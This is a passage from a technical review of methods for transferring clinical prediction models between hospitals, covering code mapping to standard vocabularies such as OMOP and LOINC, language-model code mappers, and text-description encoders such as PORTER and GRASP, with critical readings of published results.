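More than half of the 0.07 gain required no mapping. A model trained on every CareVue code gives weight to charted items that are zero for every MetaVision patient. Removing those items before training forces the model to rely on laboratory tests and prescriptions, which appear in both systems. Mapping adds a further 0.03, probably because it recovers some of the charted events and merges CareVue's many spellings of the same item.

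This was the most favourable case for concepts. For predicting death in hospital, concepts gave an AUROC at least 0.01 higher than either alternative. For predicting a long stay in the other direction, from MetaVision to CareVue, the margin was at least 0.009. When models were trained and tested within one record system, concepts lowered the AUROC by at most 0.008 compared with item codes.

Both record systems belong to one hospital, so these tests don't measure how well the method works with different staff and patients. Automatic matching is also less reliable than mapping by hand, as the year-by-year study by Nestor and colleagues showed.

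### Detailed codes or broad groups

Kiser, Eilbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Standard Vocabularies to Improve Machine Learning Model Transferability*, tested mapping between University of Utah Health and Intermountain Healthcare, two separate organisations that use record software from different companies. The models had to detect whether a surgical patient developed an infection within 30 days, using diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests from those same 30 days. They are therefore for monitoring the quality of care, not for forecasting infections. Trained reviewers at both organisations applied the same definitions to patients' charts, so at least the outcomes are comparable.

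The researchers trained models on 70% of 5,775 operations in Utah, then tested them on the remaining 30% and on 15,434 operations at Intermountain, which contributed no training data. They did this with a detailed version of the data, which used ICD codes, LOINC codes and drug names, and with a grouped version. The grouped version used the broad diagnosis categories of the Clinical Classification Software, LOINC's own groups of related tests, and 94 drug groups from Medi-Span, a commercial drug terminology. For urinary tract infections, ICD has 87 codes, of which 10 occurred only in Utah, 5 only at Intermountain, 11 at both and 61 at neither. The grouped version puts all 87 in one diagnosis category.

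Grouping removed almost all of the mismatch in codes. Of 9,559 detailed codes in the Utah training data, 5,275 (55%) also occurred at Intermountain. After grouping, Utah had 805 codes, all of which occurred at Intermountain. The table gives the AUROC for each infection.

| Infection | Detailed codes, Utah | Detailed codes, Intermountain | Groups, Utah | Groups, Intermountain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
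| Surgical site infection | 0.906 | 0.763 | 0.904 | 0.833 |
| Pneumonia | 0.953 | 0.683 | 0.994 | 0.973 |
| Sepsis | 0.964 | 0.890 | 0.948 | 0.883 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.936 | 0.929 |

Grouping raised the AUROC at Intermountain for three infections and lowered it slightly for sepsis. Kiser and colleagues still count sepsis as an improvement because they measure the drop in AUROC between the two organisations, which was smaller for the grouped model. The drop was smaller because the grouped model started with a lower AUROC. A hospital choosing between two models should compare how well they work at that hospital, and by that standard grouping did not improve sepsis prediction.

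The large gain for pneumonia is uncertain. Utah had only 44 cases, and the researchers chose the best algorithm separately for each version, so the two pneumonia models also differ in algorithm. The published intervals are only a few thousandths wide, which seems to reflect averaging over 1,000 resamples. With Intermountain's 171 cases, a 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.68 would extend about 0.04 on either side.

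Kiser and colleagues also tried Naumann's approach of keeping the detailed codes but dropping those that only one organisation used. For pneumonia, this reduced the fall in AUROC by 0.226, most of the 0.250 that grouping achieved. For surgical site infection, it achieved about half of grouping's benefit (0.035 of 0.072). For urinary tract infection, it made the fall 0.049 larger. Dropping codes takes little work, but it can discard codes that matter for the outcome. When they grouped only one kind of code for surgical site infection, grouping drugs helped most (0.054), then diagnoses (0.049), and laboratory tests least (0.012). Utah had 780 drug names that never occurred at Intermountain, which may be why grouping drugs helped so much.

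Better ranking did not make the alerts usable. Kiser and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of infections that the model finds. For sepsis, the detailed model's F1 fell from 0.469 in Utah to 0.050 at Intermountain. Sepsis occurred after 2.6% of operations there, so raising an alert for every patient would also score about 0.05. Grouping raised the model's score only to 0.092.

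Broad groups erase distinctions between codes. If hospitals merged all their codes into one, their vocabularies would overlap perfectly, but their predictions would be useless. With unlimited training data, the best model using groups could not outperform the best model using the original codes at the source hospital, because the groups can be computed from the codes. With limited data, groups can work better, as they did for urinary tract infections in Utah, because a model learns more reliably from one common category than from dozens of rare codes. Kiser and colleagues cite a comparison by Rasmy and colleagues in which models did best with diagnoses mapped to UMLS concepts and worst with the same broad categories that Kiser's team used. That comparison had no external data set, so it did not measure transfer.

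Merging codes can also create concept shift where there was none. The risk for a group $G$ at hospital $h$ depends on the mix of codes inside it:

$$P_h(y=1 \mid G) = \sum_{c \in G} P_h(c \mid G)\,P(y=1 \mid c).$$

Suppose a group contains sepsis with shock, which has a 40% risk of death at every hospital, and sepsis without shock, which has a 10% risk. If half of the source hospital's cases involve shock, its model learns a risk of 25% for the group. At a target hospital where 20% of cases involve shock, the true risk is 16%. Both hospitals use the group, so a count of shared codes would show a perfect match.

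The sensible level of detail is therefore the finest at which most codes are common at both hospitals, but there is little evidence on which level that is. Medi-Span, for instance, has five levels, and Kiser and colleagues tested only the most and least detailed.

### Conversion to OMOP

Hospitals that share data for research usually map their records to OMOP's standard concepts, which takes several kinds of expertise. *Kineret* describes how Israel's largest hospital network did this. The hospitals had extended their own vocabularies, partly in Hebrew, and the mapping tool Usagi could not process the health ministry's local additions to ICD-9. A language-based program mapped about 85% of the terms with accuracy above 0.9, and laboratory, pharmacy and other specialists mapped the remaining 15% by hand.

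In Germany, *ETL* converted health insurance data, accepting Usagi's suggestions only if the local and suggested names were identical and checking all the others. *Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC®) Applied to Microbiology* reports that, of 53 hospitals in Taiwan, 26 used their own laboratory staff for mapping and 27 outsourced the work. Both groups mapped about 82% of their tests.

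Even a careful conversion loses information, because OMOP has no standard concept for some of what hospitals record. Kohler, Boscá and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging openEHR and OMOP*, measured this loss for openEHR, a standard that defines a detailed template for each kind of clinical entry. They mapped 198 templates. Of the 291 fields that identify what an OMOP record is about, 25 (8.59%) had no standard concept and received concept 0. This percentage counts template fields, not patients' records, so the loss at a given hospital would depend on how often it uses the affected templates.

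Mapping can also lose detail without producing a concept ID of 0, which marks a code with no match. The New York Heart Association scale divides heart failure into classes by how much it limits the patient. Some openEHR records split class III into IIIa and IIIb, but the terminology has no code for either, so Kohler and colleagues mapped both to class III.

Diagnoses lose their context differently. The openEHR template for a diagnosis has 16 elements, and OMOP's diagnosis table has fields for four of them: name, onset date, resolution date and status. Ten others, including severity, body site and certainty, become separate observation records, and the comment becomes a note. Links connect all of these to the diagnosis, but OMOP has a standard concept only for the link to the cause. OMOP has no place for the time when clinicians first recognised the problem. A model that uses only the diagnosis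 concept will therefore treat mild and severe cases alike, even if the hospital recorded the difference.

### Disagreement over the right code

Some errors come from the people who assign the codes. *Encoding laboratory testing data* (Cholan, Pappas and colleagues, 2022) compared the LOINC codes that five American medical centres used with the codes the test manufacturers recommend for the same tests. The two differed for 136 of 331 tests (41%). The rate ranged from none of 29 tests at one centre to 108 of 199 at another, but the second centre did not specify its instrument models, so its comparison was less exact. The researchers chose centres with strong information technology, so ordinary hospitals may do worse.

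Many of the 136 were not mistakes. For prolactin, a hormone, one centre used 2842-3, which does not specify the laboratory method, and the manufacturer recommends 20568-2, which does. Both codes are valid. For urea nitrogen, two centres used the code for mass per volume, and the manufacturer recommends the code for moles per volume. In all of these cases, whichever code is right, a program that looks for identical codes would find no match between a hospital that follows the manufacturer and one that does not.

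Two people with the same instructions can also choose different codes. In *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic mapping, two graduate students in clinical medicine chose LOINC codes for several hundred tests and agreed on 63.4%. Most disagreements were over the sample, such as serum or plasma, and a senior physician settled them. The distinction between serum and plasma hardly matters for most prediction models, which is another reason to group tests before comparing two hospitals' lists.

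### Learning a mapping from the records

Variable names are sometimes useless for matching. When the hospital of Washington University in St Louis moved to Epic's record software in 2018, Tripathi and colleagues had to match the old variables to new ones, many of which had short and meaningless labels. For the variables they could not match by hand, a search returned thousands of candidates. They instead identified each variable by its relationships to other variables. The relationship between sex and height, for example, is probably the same in two databases even if the share of men differs. Their program uses the variables that people have already matched as reference points for the rest.

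Zhou and colleagues applied a related idea to all 50,738 codes at their seven health systems, in a program called GAME. No patient's record leaves its hospital. Each site shares only a table of how often pairs of codes occur close together in patients' records, in the form of positive pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PPMI}(a,b) = \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}\right).$$

Positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI) is 0 if two codes occur together no more often than chance would produce. If 10% of patients have a diabetes code, 8% receive the diabetes drug metformin and 6% have both, the two occur together 7.5 times as often as chance would produce, and the PPMI is the natural log of 7.5, or about 2.0. Two hospitals' local codes for HbA1c should both have high PPMI with diabetes and metformin, so their rows in the two hospitals' PPMI tables should be similar.

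These tables alone are not enough to match codes between hospitals. Software compresses each table into a matrix $U$ with one row of numbers per code, chosen so that $UU^\top$ approximates the table. Any rotation $Q$ of those rows fits equally well, because $(UQ)(UQ)^\top = UU^\top$. Each hospital's rows therefore point in arbitrary directions, and a row from Boston can't be meaningfully compared with one from Bordeaux. When Zhou and colleagues tried this comparison, the similarities had almost no correlation with mappings that people had checked. Lining up the rows requires codes that both hospitals share, and GAME uses standard codes for this purpose. It also uses the links between concepts in medical terminologies, the wording of the code names, and GPT-4's judgements about which codes have related meanings.

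The researchers tested GAME on local laboratory codes from the Veterans Affairs system that experts had already mapped to LOINC. GAME ranked the correct LOINC code first for 74.2% of them, compared with at most 62.2% for methods that used only the names or only the co-occurrence tables. The correct code was in GAME's top ten for 90.7%, but the best of the other methods reached 89.6%, so the extra information mainly improved the order of the candidates. GAME still ranks the wrong code first for about one in four local codes, so a person has to check its suggestions.

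Matching codes by their patterns of use can also cause errors, because codes with different meanings may appear alongside the same other codes. The mapping between the two Kaiser Permanente regions relied on such patterns and linked codes for left-eye surgery to a code for right-eye surgery.

### Language models as mappers

Large language models can recognise that "HbA1c" and "glycated haemoglobin" mean the same thing, but are poor at recalling identifiers. Wu and colleagues tested five models on 317 common tests with Chinese names from a hospital in Guangdong and 288 from MIMIC-IV's emergency records. The table shows the percentage of tests each model matched to the right LOINC code.

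| Model | Asked directly: Chinese / English | With a search for similar names: Chinese / English | LabBridge: Chinese / English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 / 21 | 45 / 84 | 88 / 89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 8 | 49 / 85 | 90 / 90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 / 5 | 45 / 82 | 87 / 90 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 / 0 | 42 / 77 | 83 / 81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 / 0 | 29 / 63 | 83 / 82 |

LabBridge, the researchers' own system, translates Chinese names into English, searches LOINC for similar entries, looks up background information on the test, and prompts the language model to choose a code. It repeats the choice five times, takes the majority answer, and checks that the code exists. Without the search for similar entries, no model exceeded 36%. All five models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

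LabBridge's 90% accuracy depends on choosing from a short list of 1,487 codes for commonly ordered tests. When it could choose from all 104,054 codes in LOINC, its accuracy with DeepSeek-V3 fell to 41% for the Chinese tests and 39% for the English ones. Many of the additional codes differ from the right one only in the sample, unit or method, the same details on which the two students disagreed.

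Accuracy depends on the task for other terminologies too. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025), 33 models chose primary-care codes for 437 Brazilian Portuguese phrases from a list of search results, and 28 of the models had an F1 score above 0.8. In *Large Language Models for Automating Clinical Trial Criteria Conversion*, GPT-4 had the harder task of mapping terms from clinical trials to OMOP. It found the right concept for 48.5% of 357 terms, compared with 32.0% for Usagi, and did best on drugs and worst on measurements. Accuracy also varies by model. In *Large language models for intelligent RDF knowledge graph construction* (2025), between 19% and 94% of the links that each model proposed for 108 medical terms were correct.

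A language model can also return a real code that is unusable because it comes from the wrong coding system. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared codes from language models with experts' lists for drug safety studies. Of 364 errors, 268 were codes the models had left out and 62 were codes from the wrong system, mostly valid SNOMED CT or RxNorm codes where the experts had used OMOP identifiers.

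Developers now tend to let a language model propose codes and leave the final check to ordinary software. *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (2025) describes a model that looks up candidates in OMOP's live vocabulary while a user supervises. The software behind *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a set of artificial patient records, checks each ICD code a model suggests against the official table. If the code is missing, the software searches by diagnosis name, and if that also fails, it flags the code as unconfirmed. It discards all of the model's SNOMED CT codes and finds its own.

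### Labour and remaining errors

The main objection to mapping is that it takes too much work. Naumann notes that a modern record system can contain more than 100,000 distinct items. *Breaking Digital Health Barriers Through a Large Language Model–Based Tool* (2025) adds that smaller studies often lack the staff and money that large health systems have for converting their data.

Automation has reduced the work of mapping codes but has not eliminated it. *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool* (2026) reports on a language-model tool in several hospital networks. The tool's first five suggestions included the right concept for 92.6% of diagnoses, and staff spent about 75% less time on mapping, though they still had to map 70% of cases by hand. Where hospitals shared a record system, the tool could map most terms by looking up an identical term that someone had already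 mapped.

A hospital can also greatly reduce the work of mapping by starting with the most common items. The 288 laboratory tests that Wu and colleagues took from MIMIC-IV's emergency records account for more than 99.9% of all laboratory results in those records. At ten minutes each, a specialist could check them all in 48 hours of work. Bedside charting would take longer, since CareVue alone had thousands of items, but the most common items should still come first.

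The common items are also the ones where an error does the most harm, and software does not always handle them best. On the Chinese data, LabBridge was right for 85% of the most frequent tests and 93% of the least frequent. Common substances such as potassium have several nearly identical codes, for serum, plasma and whole blood, while a test for hepatitis B antibodies is hard to confuse with anything else. Most errors on common tests are therefore probably mild, but some errors are serious. LabBridge translated the Chinese for "mucus threads in urine" as "mucilaginous proteinuria" and assigned the code for protein in urine, which can be a sign of kidney disease.

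A wrong link can do more damage than a missing one. If a code has no link, the model treats the patient as untested, but if the link is wrong, the model receives a result for a test that nobody did. The error repeats for every patient at that hospital who has the code, so it does not average out. *Assessing the harmonization of structured electronic health record data to reference terminologies* describes an audit for finding wrong links. For the 200 most frequent test names and drug names, the auditors list every standard code paired with each name and every name paired with each code. They then check whether the ingredient in the RxNorm code matches the drug name and whether the LOINC description matches the test name. The audit requires no patient outcomes, so a hospital can run it before trying any model.

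## Representing codes by their text descriptions

Most codes come with a name, and two hospitals' names for the same drug are usually more alike than their codes. Mapping uses the names to link each local code to a shared concept. A text-based model computes its input directly from the name, so nobody has to map the codes.

### From a lookup table to a text encoder

A fixed-vocabulary model stores one vector for each code in its training data. Let $V$ be the set of those codes, $c_i$ the code of a patient's $i$-th event, and $d_i$ the text description of that event. The lookup table and its text-based replacement are

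$$\text{lookup table: } \mathbf{c}_i = E(c_i), \text{ only if } c_i \in V; \qquad \text{text encoder: } \mathbf{z}_i = B(d_i), \text{ for any } d_i.$$

The text encoder $B$ is a neural network that turns text into a vector. It splits the description into words and parts of words, finds a vector for each, and combines these vectors. The list of words and parts is fixed, but its entries can spell any description. The rest of the model works as before, with $\mathbf{z}_1, \dots, \mathbf{z}_T$ in place of $\mathbf{c}_1, \dots, \mathbf{c}_T$.

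In MIMIC-III, items 222056 and 30049 are both described as "Nitroglycerin", and item 30121 as "Nitroglycerin-k". eICU uses "Nitroglycerin (mcg/min)". All of these descriptions contain the drug's name, so a good encoder should give them similar vectors. In 2021, Hur, Lee and colleagues proposed representing codes by encoding their descriptions, a method they called DescEmb (description-based embedding).

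Developers can train the encoder along with the rest of the model, or use one already trained on medical text and keep it fixed. Training the encoder adapts it to the source hospital's names, which may make it worse at handling another hospital's names.

### Early transfers between MIMIC-III and eICU

The DescEmb study used 18,536 adult medical intensive care stays from MIMIC-III and 12,818 from eICU. The inputs were up to 150 laboratory tests, drugs and infusions from the first 12 hours. The models predicted death, stays longer than three days and longer than seven days, readmission to intensive care, and the patient's diagnoses in 18 broad groups.

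The researchers trained each model on one database and tested it on the other, either with no further training (zero-shot transfer) or after training on part of the target data (few-shot transfer). The two databases share no codes, so the code-based model started with a random vector for every code in the new database. The text-based models did better in both settings on every outcome except readmission. Their advantage was greatest when they had little or no target data to train on, especially for length of stay. The paper shows these results only as curves.

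When models were trained further on all of the target data, the advantage of text came mostly from its being a better input to begin with. The study reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how many of the patients a model flags really have the outcome. Random guessing scores about the outcome's rate. For death in eICU, one text-based model scored 0.252 when trained only on eICU and 0.267 when trained on MIMIC-III first. The code-based model scored 0.240 and 0.233, so the earlier training slightly lowered its score.

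DescEmb still required an expert to choose matching columns in the two databases. For example, the result of a laboratory test is in a column called "labResult" in eICU and "VALUENUM" in MIMIC-III. Hur, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *GenHPF*, removed this step by writing the whole event as text:

$$\mathbf{m}_i = f\big(\text{event type},\ \text{name}_1, \text{value}_1,\ \text{name}_2, \text{value}_2, \dots\big).$$

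Here $f$ is the event encoder, and the names and values come from every column except those containing only whole numbers, such as patient identifiers. The model can learn that the columns "labResult" and "VALUENUM" play the same role. The text also needs far fewer distinct units, since the MIMIC-III data in this study had 10,434 distinct codes but the text of the events used only 3,321 distinct parts of words.

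GenHPF was tested on 12 outcomes in MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU. Its AUROC was 0.026 higher than that of the competing models on average across the transfer tests, and 0.125 higher with no training data from the target database. When trained on all the target data, it did at least as well as a model trained only on that data, except in the transfer from MIMIC-III to eICU.

The 0.125 figure is a generous measure of what text contributes, because some of the competing models used random vectors for unfamiliar codes. GenHPF also beat two programs that align code systems automatically, which is a harder test. The transfer tests included no model with hand-mapped codes, so they cannot show whether text is as good as careful mapping.

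### Separate paths for words and numbers

PORTER, a three-part model by Guo, Vettese and colleagues (2026), combines text input with pretraining on the records of about 2.1 million SickKids patients.

The text encoder is BioLORD, a fairly small language model with 109 million parameters. Its developers trained it to give the names of medical concepts vectors close to those of their definitions. PORTER writes each event in a template, such as "Measurement:" followed by the name of the test, and adds any non-numeric result or the drug's route. The encoder stays fixed, so each distinct description needs encoding only once. At a new hospital, PORTER encodes the new descriptions and stores the vectors.

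A separate numeric pathway handles measured values. For a result $v$ with a reference range from $a$ to $b$, it computes the scaled value

$$s = \frac{v-a}{b-a}, \text{ limited to between } -2 \text{ and } 3.$$

A value at the bottom of the normal range gives 0 and one at the top gives 1. If the range for potassium is 3.5 to 5.0, a result of 4.1 gives 0.4 and a result of 6.5 gives 2. When the record has no reference range, the pathway uses the logarithm instead:

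$$s = \frac{\ln(1+|v|)}{7}, \text{ limited to between } 0 \text{ and } 1.5.$$

Three flags indicate whether there is a number and which formula applies. A small network turns $s$ and the flags into two vectors, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which adjust the vector from the text:

$$\mathbf{h} = (1+\gamma) \odot \mathbf{h}_{\text{text}} + \beta,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For an event with no number, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are zero and the text vector passes through unchanged.

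Scaling by the reference range also removes most differences in units. If two hospitals use the same normal glucose range, 3.3 to 5.5 mmol/L (about 59 to 99 mg/dL), a result of 4.9 mmol/L (88 mg/dL) scales to 0.73 in either unit.

The temporal backbone is a neural network with 115.6 million parameters that takes in the event vectors in order, along with the patient's age in days at each event. During pretraining it learns to predict which code from a fixed SickKids list comes next, so PORTER still has a fixed output vocabulary. After pretraining, the researchers discard the part of the model that predicts codes, keep the backbone fixed, and train a logistic regression for each outcome on the patient summaries the backbone produces.

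When SickKids patients were described with the names used in pretraining, PORTER and a fixed-vocabulary model with the same backbone both had a mean AUROC of 0.884 over 74 prediction tasks. Using text therefore made no difference to average performance at the source hospital when there were many labelled patients, but PORTER did better when there were few.

### Changing only the names

Guo, Vettese and colleagues designed a transfer test that changes only the names of clinical events, whereas most such tests change the patients, the hospital and the codes at once. They pretrained PORTER on SickKids records with OMOP names, then described the same patients and events with the names in the hospital's own database. The outcomes and the split into training and test patients also stayed the same. The two versions had only two descriptions in common.

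The table gives the mean AUROC for this test and for transfer to MIMIC-IV. The random-vector model is PORTER with the text encoder replaced by a lookup table that assigns each description its own random vector.

| Model | SickKids, names from pretraining | SickKids, hospital's own names | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| PORTER | 0.884 | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| Random vectors | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| Fixed vocabulary, pretrained on OMOP codes at SickKids | 0.884 | Cannot run | 0.810 |
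| Fixed vocabulary, pretrained on the target's own codes | Same model as above | 0.873 | 0.848 |

The researchers report that, in the middle column, PORTER recovers 97.1% of the AUROC of the model pretrained on the hospital's own names. This slightly overstates the result, because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Measured from 0.5, PORTER keeps 93% of the other model's gain (0.348 of 0.373).

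The random-vector model helps show where this performance comes from. Identical descriptions get identical random vectors, but "glucose" and "blood sugar" get unrelated ones. With the names from pretraining, random vectors lower the AUROC by only 0.005, because the backbone can learn from the records what each vector stands for, much as a lookup table does. With the hospital's own names, almost every vector is new to the backbone, and the AUROC falls to 0.780.

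A model can score roughly 0.780 without using the meaning of any name, because it still has the events' times and values and its classifiers are trained on the new names. The text encoder raises the score by 0.068 to 0.848, about three-quarters of the way to the 0.873 of the model pretrained on those names.

Every test in the table, including those on MIMIC-IV, used a local classifier, so the results do not show how PORTER would perform at a hospital without labelled outcomes of its own.

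Another measurement suggests that a classifier trained on PORTER's summaries would do worse if the code names changed. The researchers calculated the distance between the summaries of each pair of test patients, once with the OMOP names and once with the hospital's names. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.61, and it would be 1 if the names made no difference. The classifier would therefore receive noticeably different inputs after the change.

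A larger encoder did not help. With the hospital's names, Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) had an AUROC of 0.840 and BGE-M3 (about 0.6 billion) had an AUROC of 0.818. The encoders with higher AUROCs also better preserved the distances between patients. BioLORD's training on medical names and definitions probably suits short descriptions better than general training does.

The SickKids test is also a favourable case because the hospital's own names came from a curated research database and were in English, like the OMOP names. Names taken directly from a live record system may be harder to interpret.

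### From Toronto to Boston

On MIMIC-IV, PORTER's mean AUROC over 36 tasks was 0.823, compared with 0.810 for the fixed-vocabulary model, which dropped 69% of events. PORTER dropped none and did better on 31 of the tasks. A model pretrained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.848, so PORTER closed about a third of the gap (0.013 of 0.038). The remaining two-thirds cannot be due to dropped events, but may reflect differences between children in Toronto and adults in Boston, differences in care, or names that the encoder represents badly.

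Random vectors scored 0.812, so the meaning of the names added only 0.011 here. This is probably because both hospitals' records were in OMOP form and shared 1,153 descriptions. The backbone had therefore already been trained on the random vectors for events with those descriptions, which are probably among the most frequent.

PORTER needed its numeric pathway to beat the fixed-vocabulary model. With text descriptions but no numbers, it scored 0.804 on MIMIC-IV, below that model, which does receive numbers, in the form of ten ranges for each test.

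Another approach is to write the patient's whole history as one document and have a general language model turn it into a vector. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders*, found that this performs about as well as a specialised EHR foundation model on 15 tasks, without pretraining on patients' records. When Guo, Vettese and colleagues tried a similar method at SickKids, its mean AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.884 for PORTER. The document method also took 329 times as much computation as PORTER over all 74 tasks, because the language model had to process every patient again for each task. It took less computation than PORTER only up to about 256 admissions per task. The researchers did not test it on another hospital's records.

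### Adding medical knowledge to the names

A name may contain too little information for an encoder. OMOP has one concept for a 100 mg aspirin tablet and another for the same tablet made by Pfizer, and hospitals may choose either. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MedRep*, built vectors for 1.8 million OMOP concepts in three steps, then used them to vary the training data:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes a short clinical description of each concept from its name.
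2. A smaller language model turns the name and the description into a vector.
3. A third network adjusts the vectors so that concepts which OMOP links, such as a drug and its ingredient, move closer together. A penalty keeps them from drifting too far from the text vectors.
4. During training on patients, the software randomly replaces some concepts with one of their 30 nearest neighbours. This gives the model practice with concepts that the source hospital never uses.

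The researchers trained four existing models on MIMIC-IV, with and without MedRep, to predict death in hospital, a stay of more than a week and readmission within 30 days. They then applied the models unchanged to Stanford's EHRSHOT data and to data from Seoul National University Hospital. Unlike the PORTER tests, these tests used no local outcomes for training. The MIMIC-IV vocabulary lacked the concepts for 19% of the Stanford entries and 36% of the Seoul entries.

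MedRep raised the mean external AUROC of Med-BERT from 0.715 to 0.771, BEHRT from 0.725 to 0.756 and a variant of BEHRT from 0.726 to 0.759. RETAIN, an older model without pretraining, barely improved. The paper gives an impossible external value for RETAIN, but the other averages imply a change from 0.664 to about 0.668. Even with MedRep, Med-BERT scored far below its AUROC of 0.865 on MIMIC-IV patients.

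Kim and colleagues also tested MedRep's parts separately on Med-BERT. The mean AUROC over all three hospitals was 0.768 without MedRep and 0.788 with the text vectors alone. Adding only the OMOP links to the text vectors lowered it to 0.783, and adding only the replacements lowered it to 0.786. All the parts together gave 0.806. The text vectors therefore account for about half of the gain, and the other two parts helped only in combination.

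Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, add a concept's place in a classification without training anything, because encoders handle rare, specific codes badly. In their tests, BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical papers, placed a diagnosis code closer to its true parent category than to unrelated ones 85.1% of the time for the broadest categories, but only 58.6% of the time for the most specific codes.

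SMI encodes the description at each level of the classification and adds up the vectors:

$$\mathbf{e}_i^{\text{SMI}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathbf{e}^{(\ell)}_{a_i^{(\ell)}},$$

where $a_i^{(\ell)}$ is the category at level $\ell$ that contains code $i$. For E11.2, type 2 diabetes with kidney complications, the five levels are endocrine disease, two categories of diabetes with complications, type 2 diabetes, and the code itself. A rare code thus gets most of its vector from broad categories with common names.

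On MIMIC-IV, this raised the AUROC for predicting death within 90 days of discharge from 0.861 with BioBERT alone to 0.874. The share of rare drugs that appeared among the model's top 15 suggestions rose from 37.6% to 41.4%.

The evidence on transfer is weaker. Song and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the patient vectors from each of ten eICU hospitals and measured how unusual other hospitals' patients were under that model. The average difference was 50.8 with SMI and 74.1 with BioBERT. A smaller difference means the hospitals' patients look more similar, but it doesn't measure prediction, and giving every patient the same vector would reduce it to zero. The researchers had also converted the eICU records to 72 diagnosis categories and 241 drug codes, so the test contained no local codes, which are not in the classification until someone maps them to it.

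Adding the vectors for the higher levels also cannot help to separate two codes in the same category. If two codes share all four higher levels, the difference between their sums is just the difference between the codes' own vectors. This is harmless when two hospitals use neighbouring codes for the same condition, but a model may confuse neighbouring codes that carry different risks.

### Transfer between countries

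Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions across countries*, tested text vectors on more than a million people. Their method, GRASP, uses an OpenAI embedding model to convert OMOP concept names into vectors, which it stores in a table. The embedding model receives only the names, so no patient data leave the hospital. A neural network then combines a person's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures and drugs to predict the onset of 21 diseases and death from any cause.

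The researchers trained GRASP on 391,921 participants in UK Biobank, then applied it without further training to 253,991 people in Finland's FinnGen study and 386,755 patients of Mount Sinai in New York. They measured accuracy with the C-index, which resembles the AUROC but also accounts for when events happen. The figures below are gains over a model that uses only age and sex.

Within UK Biobank, GRASP gained 0.081, compared with 0.069 for the same network with random vectors and 0.078 for the tree-based method XGBoost. These differences are small, as they were for PORTER at SickKids, but GRASP outperformed both alternatives on average in the other two countries. The improvement was statistically significant for 12 of the 22 outcomes in Finland and 5 in New York.

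Another test comes closer to using a model with no mapping. The average gain was 0.056 with the Mount Sinai diagnoses converted to OMOP concepts, but 0.036 when the researchers left them as ICD-10-CM codes and used only the codes' names, and performance was worse for 9 of the 22 outcomes. XGBoost could not run on the unmapped codes. Text thus kept about two-thirds of the gain without mapping, but mapping was still worth doing where it was available. Adding related concepts to the descriptions made little difference in this study, although SMI's results might suggest otherwise.

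Zhang (2026), in *Bridging the EHR Divide*, used text descriptions to match codes when transferring models from Taiwan to the United States. Zhang trained a separate network for each outcome on the insurance records of 3.99 million people from 1996 to 2013, so that patients who went on to have the outcome received similar vectors. The networks have a fixed vocabulary of Taiwanese codes. For each Stanford code without an existing link to that vocabulary, an encoder found the Taiwanese code with the most similar description, and the match was accepted if the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, exceeded 0.8.

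The networks then trained further on Stanford patients. The table compares their AUPRC with the best published result from four other models, both with very few labelled patients (the benchmark's 16-shot setting) and with all of them.

| Outcome at Stanford | Few labels: best other model | Few labels: from Taiwan | All labels: best other model | All labels: from Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack within a year | 0.118 | 0.153 | 0.184 | 0.191 |
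| High blood lipids within a year | 0.183 | 0.234 | 0.258 | 0.297 |
| Lupus within a year | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.179 | 0.093 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.517 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.297 | 0.243 | 0.412 | 0.343 |
| Intensive care | 0.181 | 0.090 | 0.324 | 0.138 |

With few labels, the Taiwanese records helped predict new diseases, but for intensive care the networks scored half as well as the best other model. The comparison gives Zhang's method an advantage, because the networks had also learned from the outcomes of Taiwanese patients. In a test on MIMIC-IV, the study also found that pretraining on Taiwanese records raised the AUROC for death within 90 days from 0.888 to 0.914. That test relied on existing links between code systems, so it is not evidence about text descriptions.

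Unlike PORTER and GRASP, matching each code to its nearest known neighbour can map several Stanford codes to the same Taiwanese code, which erases the differences between them. Raising the similarity threshold reduces these collisions but leaves more codes without a match. Zhang counted the collisions but did not check whether the matches were clinically correct.

### When descriptions mislead the encoder

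Text-based models depend on descriptions that are present, readable and specific. Abbreviations are a common problem. "PHTN" has at least three meanings, and an encoder gives it the same vector for all of them unless the description includes context. The tokenizer splits misspellings and unusual abbreviations into word fragments that may have little to do with the concept.

Some variables have no useful description, such as the short, meaningless labels that the hospital in St Louis found in its new record system. The encoder still returns a vector for these labels, but the vector is not informative. Using a language model to expand names into longer descriptions, as in MedRep, does not solve this, because the model has to guess what a name like "TPM-" means and may produce a fluent description of the wrong condition.

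Language differences between hospitals are a further difficulty. Hur, Oh and colleagues state that one text encoder can serve all institutions that use the same language, but an encoder trained on English medical text may represent a Korean or Hebrew name poorly. In the LabBridge study, searching LOINC for similar names worked far better for English test names than for Chinese ones. Translating the names first or using a multilingual encoder may help. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) extends text-based prediction to records in several languages.

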